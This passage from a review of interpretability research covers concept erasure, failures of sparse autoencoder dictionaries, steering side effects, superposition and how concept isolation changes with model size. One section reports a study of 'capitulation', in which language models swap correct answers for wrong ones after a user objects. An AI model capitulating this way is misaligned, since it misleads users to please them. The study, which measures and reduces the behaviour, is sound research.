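The edit can separate two meanings of one word. After the researchers erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still describe Prince Harry. Erasing Valentine's Day from Llama also affected related words. The model still described the scent of a rose, but it defined "romance" as a style of music and got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film. Such failures were most common for words that rarely occur outside texts about the erased concept. EMBER changed at most 174 embeddings per concept, about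 0.1 percent of the vocabulary, so a general test would seldom include an affected word.

Multiple-choice questions can also understate damage to similar domains. On Gemma, CRISP reduced similar-domain accuracy from 89 to 71 percent on multiple-choice questions and from 82 to 42 percent on open-ended ones. With EMBER added, accuracy on the open-ended questions was 69 percent. The researchers had tuned every method on the multiple-choice version, so other settings might have done less harm. Still, a selectivity test that uses only one question format could seriously underestimate the damage from an edit.

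### How dictionaries misplace concepts

A dictionary edit is selective only if the latents separate concepts in the way the researcher needs. They may not if there is feature splitting, where several latents share one concept. For example, a dictionary might have separate latents for French politics, French food and French football, but none for France as a whole. Zeroing the politics latent leaves the model's knowledge of French food intact. To remove France completely, the researcher has to find all three, and each may also contain something else, such as football in general. In the PISCES experiments, the more latents that had to be edited for a concept, the lower the model's MMLU score tended to be afterwards, with a correlation of −0.64. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the likely cause is the reconstruction error that builds up with each edit.

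Absorption is the opposite problem, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general concept. It happens because training rewards sparsity. Suppose every text about a European country contains the direction e, and a text about France contains e + s, where s represents what is particular to France. The directions e and s are perpendicular and each has length 1. A dictionary with separate directions for e and s needs two latents active at 1 each for a text about France, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary with e and the combined direction (e + s)/√2 can reconstruct the same text perfectly with one latent active at about 1.41. Its penalty is lower, so training favours it.

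In that dictionary, the latent for "European country" is active on texts about Spain and Italy but zero on texts about France. Ablating it to remove the concept therefore leaves part of the target in place, because the ablation does nothing on texts about France. Ablating the France latent has an off-target effect because it also removes e. The model may then lose the information that the country is in Europe, when the researcher only wanted to hide which country it was. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) cites earlier work which found that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity does not eliminate absorption.

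Part of a concept may also stay in the reconstruction error, for example because an L1 penalty shrinks the latents' values. Bal measured this shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and recalculating their values to best fit the activations. In an autoencoder with an L1 penalty, trained on a toy network, the values rose by 22.5 percent on average. If the new values are right, zeroing an original latent while keeping the reconstruction error removes only about 82 percent of what the latent stands for. The values hardly changed in a TopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest latents. However, concepts missing from a TopK autoencoder's dictionary still end up in the error.

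### Matching latents that do nothing

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether it contains a direction close to a known feature. Bal tested whether editing a latent with such a direction has the expected effect, using a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions and a TopK autoencoder with 128 latents. Every feature had a latent whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But for two features with cosines above 0.999, the matching latent was never active when the feature was present, so ablating it did nothing.

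This happened because the toy network had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. The autoencoder learned one latent for each pair, and since latents can't be negative, the latent was active for only one of the two features. Ablating the latent therefore didn't remove the other feature, but steering by subtracting its direction increased that feature, with an effect over 200 times as large as the average effect on the remaining features. A researcher who saw no effect from the ablation might wrongly conclude that the network didn't use the feature.

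A worse dictionary had more inactive matches, but the number varied between runs. In the first run, the closest latent was never active for 17 of the 22 features, although some of these latents were poor matches. When Bal retrained everything under stricter controls, 18 features had a latent above the 0.90 threshold, and for three of them that latent was never active.

Bal then applied the test to GPT-2 Small, using a published dictionary and 83 concepts with sixteen example prompts each. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the difference-in-means direction, and one of those latents was never active. For the seven, ablating the latent changed the scores of the concept's own words a median of 1.6 times as much as the scores of other concepts' words, compared with 134 times in the toy network. The sample is small and the concept directions are only estimates, but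 an edit with a ratio of 1.6 is barely selective. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Predicting side effects

If some latents are better to edit than others, it would help to identify them without testing every one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tried this with 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each latent's direction to the activation at the last token and measured the edit's stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the edit changes next-token scores across texts. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that change by more than 0.05. For the screening test described below, Duan divided collateral spread by the size of the edit's effect on the token scores, so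 that a latent wouldn't seem to have few side effects just because its edit had little effect overall.

The predictions used properties of each latent that can be calculated without steering, including how close its direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which other latents tend to be active at the same time, and how strongly the direction by itself affects the token scores. A regression on these properties predicted the latents' ranking by collateral spread with a rank correlation of 0.56 on GPT-2, 0.61 on Pythia, 0.38 on Gemma and 0.63 on Llama.

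The most useful property differed between models. On GPT-2 it was closeness to other dictionary directions (correlation 0.47), as one would expect if overlap causes the spread. On Pythia and Llama it was the direct effect on token scores.

Duan also used the predictions to choose latents the regression had not seen, and steered with them on new texts. On Llama, the latents with the best predictions had 26 percent less collateral spread relative to their effect than those with the worst. The reduction was 13 percent on GPT-2 and 4 percent on Gemma, with no reliable difference on Pythia. When Duan replaced the Llama dictionary with one four times as large, the predictions still worked, but choosing latents by them no longer reliably reduced the spread.

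Some collateral spread is a proper result of the edit. Adding a France direction should activate later latents for Paris and the French language if the model uses the France concept to compute them. The measure counts these changes together with those caused by overlap. Choosing latents with low spread could therefore favour concepts that few computations use, even if edits to widely used concepts are just as precise.

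### Is the dictionary itself the problem?

Some of these failures might come from how researchers choose and edit latents, and others from the directions in the dictionary. Random dictionaries help separate these causes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which either the dictionary directions or the encoder kept their random starting values. Probes that used five latents did only 3 to 8 percent worse with these autoencoders than with fully trained ones. In a third version, the directions could move slightly from their starting values, and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about as well as those of ordinary autoencoders, and sometimes better.

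Together with the near-identical scores on RAVEL, these results suggest that a good choice of latents can make up for a dictionary that has learned very little. A test of a dictionary edit should therefore include a random dictionary as a control, with latents chosen by the same method. If both dictionaries give equally selective edits, the selectivity does not depend on the learned directions.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested the directions more directly in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial data with a known dictionary. The training data left out certain combinations of features, and the test used those combinations. When the researchers searched the true dictionary for the best sparse combination for each activation, they recovered the features almost perfectly, even with 10,000 of them. The same search with an autoencoder's dictionary hardly improved on the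 autoencoder's own encoder, because the dictionary's directions were too far from the true ones.

An older approach alternates between finding the latents and updating the dictionary. It learned much better directions than the autoencoders did with up to about 500 features, but it also failed with more. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between its directions and the true ones was only about 0.25. Projecting out such a direction would reduce the reading of the intended feature by about 6 percent.

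The true dictionary of a language model is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare the accuracy of probes on the latents. On Gemma 2 2B, probes on the alternating method's latents were 95.8 percent accurate on average, compared with 94.6 percent for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6 percent for probes on the activations themselves. The gaps are small, and the study did not edit the model. But if the results on artificial data carry over to language models, a more accurate way of calculating latents, such as gradient pursuit, will do little to make edits more selective until the dictionaries improve.

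## Are concepts easier to isolate in larger models?

Most of the dictionary edits described so far were made to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the most capable models are much larger. Whether the results carry over depends on how representations change with model size. A larger model's activation vectors usually have more dimensions, so unrelated directions can overlap less. But a larger model also learns more features, and may use each of them in more computations.

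Extra dimensions make little difference to unrelated concepts, because random overlap is already tiny. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions reduces the typical cosine between two random directions from 1/64 to 1/128. Projecting out one direction then lowers an unrelated feature's reading by 0.006 percent instead of 0.02 percent. Size matters more for related concepts, such as France and Belgium. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that tend to be active together had perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions, so the France and Belgium directions might overlap less in a wider model. But if a larger model can answer more kinds of questions about France, more of its components may read the France direction, and removing that direction would then affect more answers.

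### Superposition and scaling laws

A model's loss, its average prediction error, falls predictably as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trace part of this pattern to overlap between features. They trained a version of the toy network in which some features are more common than others, and added a setting that controls how many features the network stores in its m dimensions.

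When the network was set to store few features, it kept roughly the most common ones without overlap and ignored the rest. Its loss came from the ignored features and so depended on how common they were. If the frequency of the r-th most common feature is proportional to 1/r^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13 percent.

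When they set it to store all the features, the loss came from overlap instead. It was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width halved it. The reason is geometric. Among ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap (the size of its cosine) of

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. In 1,000 dimensions, κ is 0.0300 for 10,000 vectors and 0.0316 for a million. A hundred times as many features therefore raises the minimum by only 5 percent, whereas four times the width roughly halves it. So a larger model can store far more features and still have less overlap between a typical pair.

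Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined, and the models' loss fell with width about as the toy network predicts.

The scaling result implies more selective edits only if the overlaps that matter for an edit also shrink in wider models. The formula gives the smallest overlap that geometry allows, but related features may overlap much more, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's concept directions in Gemma 2 9B suggest. The scaling result doesn't show whether such features move apart in wider models. The formula also covers only one pair of features at a time, while the total interference in a text grows with the number of active features.

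In the toy network, the vectors for common features were longer and overlapped less with one another. The number of these well-represented features grew roughly as m²/2, where m is the network's width, until it included every feature. If language models behave similarly, widely discussed concepts should be the easiest to isolate at any size, and less common ones should become similarly easy to isolate as models get wider.

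### How fast the number of features might grow

Superposition theory usually counts features per neuron or per dimension, but a model's performance depends mainly on its number of parameters. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) argues that these two facts are hard to reconcile.

A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its width squared times its number of layers, so model B can be twice as wide as model A and have the same number of parameters if it has a quarter as many layers. Earlier experiments found that such changes in shape hardly affect performance. If both models also learn the same features, B must store twice as many per neuron, because it has half as many neurons in total (2 × ¼). But in the theory of superposition, the limit on how densely a model can pack features depends on how rarely they are active, which is a property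 of the training text and therefore the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition is not a complete account of how models represent features, or equally good models do not learn the same ones.

One possibility is that the number of features in a layer grows with the square of its width, as the number of parameters does. Adler and Shavit's limit on how many features a layer can compute is also nearly quadratic in width. Doubling the width would then allow about four times as many features, or twice as many per dimension. By Liu and colleagues' geometry, a typical pair of features could still overlap less than in the narrower layer.

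Katta's contradiction arises only if model A already packs its features as densely as the theory allows. If A has spare room, B can pack its features more tightly. The argument also compares two model shapes of the same size, so it does not predict how many features a larger model will learn.

### Do neurons become more selective?

The earliest evidence on size comes from individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, limiting each probe to a few neurons. On average, features were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models. However, while some features gained a neuron of their own as model size increased, others split into finer features or hardly changed.

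A more recent study, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models of up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers ran pairs of similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen 2.5 families on about 10 million tokens of the same text. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart, measured by the correlation between their activations.

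The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matched ones, so their share of the total is about a fifth as large. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

To measure selectivity, Dravid and colleagues compared the vector that each neuron writes to the residual stream with the output vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. A neuron scored high if its vector was much more similar to those of a few tokens than to the rest. In Pythia, the average score of the matched neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero. In a parallel test on vision models, the matched neurons also became more selective, but the others became less so.

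Dravid and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. A cleaner neuron helps most when the feature is important and still badly mixed with others. As the network grows, more features can get a clean neuron, and the neurons that were already clean become cleaner. But the number of rare features grows faster, and most of them remain mixed.

One matched neuron in Pythia 6.9B is highly selective for JavaScript. When the researchers used its activation to pick JavaScript functions out of code in several languages, it scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that is 1 when a selection contains every right item and no wrong ones. An unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06.

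A neuron like this activates selectively, but the effect of an edit also depends on what the neuron writes. If the JavaScript neuron's output vector overlaps with the direction for Python, projecting out that vector would also weaken the representation of Python. Other neurons and attention heads may write JavaScript information too, so silencing one neuron might remove only a small part of the concept. If many later components use that information, removing it will have wide effects, even if a single neuron represents it cleanly. More selective neurons in larger models are therefore a reason to expect cleaner dictionaries, but not direct evidence that edits will be more selective.

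### Swaps and ablations at different sizes

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares three Claude models on the 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the J-lens vector for that step produced the new answer in 27 trials (54 percent) on Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 35 trials (70 percent) on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If we treat the trials as independent samples, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 35 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

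In another test with a similar result, the researchers told the models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept tended to appear in the J-lens readout more often in larger models. Larger models may therefore use J-lens vectors more reliably, or the vectors may be better estimates of the directions those models use. Either would make it easier to change the target. But neither test measured what else changed, and if a larger model relies on these vectors for more of its reasoning, ablating one could do more damage.

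The study's closest comparison of side effects comes from an ablation that made Claude's descriptions of experience more mechanical. This ablation was less selective on Haiku because the model lost coherence first. In Haiku, describing experience and staying coherent may be less separate, or the edit may have been stronger, since removing ten directions takes away a larger share of a shorter activation. The study does not establish whether smaller models have an equally rich J-space, a smaller or less reliable one, or none.

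Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reported a similar pattern when it added the J-lens for ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. In the smaller models, swaps easily overshot and needed fewer edited layers to get the desired result. The observation is informal and comes without figures. Differences in depth may explain it, since five layers are a quarter of a 20-layer model but only a sixteenth of an 80-layer one.

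Larger models may not be consistently easier or harder to steer. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Soo and colleagues found that the effectiveness of steering varied non-linearly with model size. They also found that moderate steering changed behaviour while preserving the model's abilities, whereas stronger steering increasingly reduced performance.

The erasure experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues in the previous section allow another rough comparison. All four methods did less damage to similar domains on Llama 3.1 8B than on Gemma 2 2B, though the difference was small for PISCES. MEMIT and ELM also removed less of the target on Llama, which might explain their lower damage. RMU and PISCES removed more of it, as one would expect if concepts were easier to isolate in larger models. However, the two models differ in training data and architecture as well as size.

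### A direction that becomes usable at 7 billion parameters

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation in eight models from two families. A model capitulates when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one after the user objects. The researchers asked factual questions and followed each answer with a user objection, such as "That doesn't sound right to me." They looked for a direction that separates cases where the model capitulates from those where it keeps its answer.

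They estimated the direction as a difference in means, comparing only cases that involved the same question, and tested it on questions left out of the estimate. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random case of capitulation lies further along the direction than a random case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance. They decided in advance that a usable direction had to score at least 0.70. In three of the models, they also projected out the direction at every layer and measured the change in how often the model capitulated.

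| Model | AUROC | Change in capitulation after ablation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.678 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.617 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.720 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.569 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.655 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |

Only the three largest models reached 0.70. The same procedure perfectly separated conversations with an objection from those without one in all eight models, so the low scores aren't due to a broken procedure. Ablation had a clear effect only on Qwen 7B, where capitulation fell from 17.8 to 13.0 percent. The model kept more of its answers and did not just decline to answer more often.

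Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that ablation works when the direction scores well above the threshold. Their results fit this, but they ran only three tests and did not try the ablation on Qwen 14B. The trend with size is also less certain than it would seem from eight models. Meta made the two small Llama models by removing parts of the 8B model and training what was left to imitate larger models, so the small models may have kept some of the 8B model's representations. The Qwen models were all trained separately, but their scores do not rise steadily with size. The 14B model may have scored lower than the 7B because it rarely capitulated, which left only 61 usable questions instead of 75.

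The study offers little evidence about selectivity. The ablation could also change the model's first answer, before any objection, but the researchers compared only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the ablation. The comparison therefore excluded any questions where the ablation made a correct first answer wrong. The direction may also partly reflect the type of objection, because the two cases compared for each question always involved different types, such as an appeal to an expert and an appeal to other people's opinions.

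The researchers describe five problems of measurement, several of them large enough to create or hide an effect of 5 points:

- **Numerical precision.** Running the same model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed the outcome of about one conversation in ten.
- **Withdrawn answers.** Some replies give up the correct answer without offering another. Counting these as capitulation reversed a comparison between two types of objection on Qwen 1.5B, although the reversed result was not statistically significant.
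- **Wording.** Some objections led the model to dispute the premise, for instance by pointing out that it has no friends. Depending on the model, between 50 and 99 percent of the apparent withdrawals were of this kind.
- **Software.** With the code needed for ablation, Llama 8B got stuck repeating itself in 13 percent of conversations, compared with under 1 percent in the usual code. This happened equally often with and without the ablation.
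- **Statistical thresholds.** In a search for attention heads that predict capitulation, a threshold based on the normal distribution rejected the best head in Qwen 7B, although that head passed a test that corrected for searching through hundreds of heads.

These problems are especially serious when comparing models of different sizes because they affect some models more than others. Disputed premises made up nearly all the apparent withdrawals in Qwen 0.5B but only half in Llama 3B, and Llama 8B had a problem with repetition that Qwen 7B did not. A difference between two models may come from the test rather than from their sizes.

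### What else changes with size

A small model may not have learned a concept. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this with networks that learn a mixture of tasks. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. A network of width N ends up with the N features of highest utility.

For example, suppose one task makes up 95 percent of the data and another makes up 5 percent, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038 for the first five features of the common task, and 0.05 and 0.013 for the first two features of the rare one. A network of width 4 stores only the first four features of the common task. A network of width 5 also stores the first feature of the rare task.

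During training, a narrow network briefly learns something from each example of the rare task, then forgets it while training on the common one. A wide network has largely finished learning the common task, so further examples of that task change its weights less. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. The interference in this study is between weight updates during training, which is different from overlap between directions in a finished model. But the result means that an edit aimed at a rare concept may fail in a small model because the model has learned little about that concept.

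Even if two models both know a concept, a researcher may estimate its direction more accurately in one of them. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict how well steering works. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

where μ is the difference in means and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within the two groups of activations. They tested it on a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, with 38 datasets. The correlation between this ratio and the effect of steering was 0.76 overall, and it was not consistently higher in the larger models. For instance, it was 0.81 in Qwen 3 4B and 0.77 in Qwen 3 14B.

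To find out what the ratio measures, they simulated activations with known feature directions. They varied the number of dimensions from 512 to 5,120, the number of features per dimension (1, 10 or 100), how much the features overlapped, and how many were active at once. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, −0.33 with the number of active features, and practically zero with the largest overlap between features. The ratio therefore mainly reflects how accurate the estimate is, and only weakly how crowded the space is.

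A simplified version of the simulation shows why more dimensions may not make the estimate more accurate. Suppose the target feature is 0.8 units stronger in texts with the concept than in texts without it. Each text also contains 40 unrelated features, picked at random, which each add 3 units in roughly perpendicular directions. With 400 texts in each group, the unrelated features do not fully average out, and they leave an error of length √(2 × 40 × 3² / 400) = 1.34 in the difference in means. The cosine between the difference in means and the true direction is then 0.8/√(0.8² + 1.34²), or about 0.51.

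This calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions. Using 1,600 texts per group raises the cosine to 0.77, while increasing the number of active features from 40 to 120 lowers it to 0.33. If a larger model activates more features on the same texts, its concept directions could therefore be harder to estimate, unless it also represents the concept more strongly.

Training matters too. Yan and colleagues edited film recommendations on three models of nearly the same size, and the edit spread on only one of them. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so an edit at the same relative depth leaves more layers after it that could rebuild the concept or spread the damage.

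Dictionary size also complicates comparisons of dictionary edits across models, because the results would reflect the dictionary as well as the model. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has four latents per dimension for a 4,096-dimensional activation, but only one per dimension for a 16,384-dimensional activation. Using the same number of latents for a smaller and a larger model could leave more of the larger model's features mixed together, while using more latents for the larger model could split a concept across more of them. Even on a single Llama model, Duan's method for choosing latents worked reliably with one dictionary but not with a larger one.

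Differences in edit strength are perhaps the easiest way to get a misleading comparison between small and large models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested several steering methods on two models and found that stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects on language quality, task performance and reliability. If a researcher adds a vector of length 10 to activations of length 50 in a small model and length 200 in a large one, the edit is 20 percent of the activation's length in the small model but only 5 percent in the large one. The large model could then show fewer side effects just because the edit was relatively weaker.

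No published study appears to have applied the same concept ablation and the same kind of dictionary edit to a series of model sizes with matched controls. Such a study would need models that one developer had trained separately at each size on the same data, and concepts that even the smallest model knew well. For each model, the researchers would adjust the edit until it removed the same share of the target concept, then compare the damage with the damage from an equally large edit to an unrelated concept. They would also have to repeat the dictionary edit with several dictionary sizes.

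The type of damage would help to identify its cause. If ablating the France direction harmed answers about Belgium less as models grew, and the advantage of a dictionary edit over plain projection also shrank, then the directions for related concepts had probably moved apart. If both edits still affected questions about France's currency, language and cities as much as before, the better explanation would be that the model uses the same direction to answer all of them, and a larger model would not make the edit any narrower.
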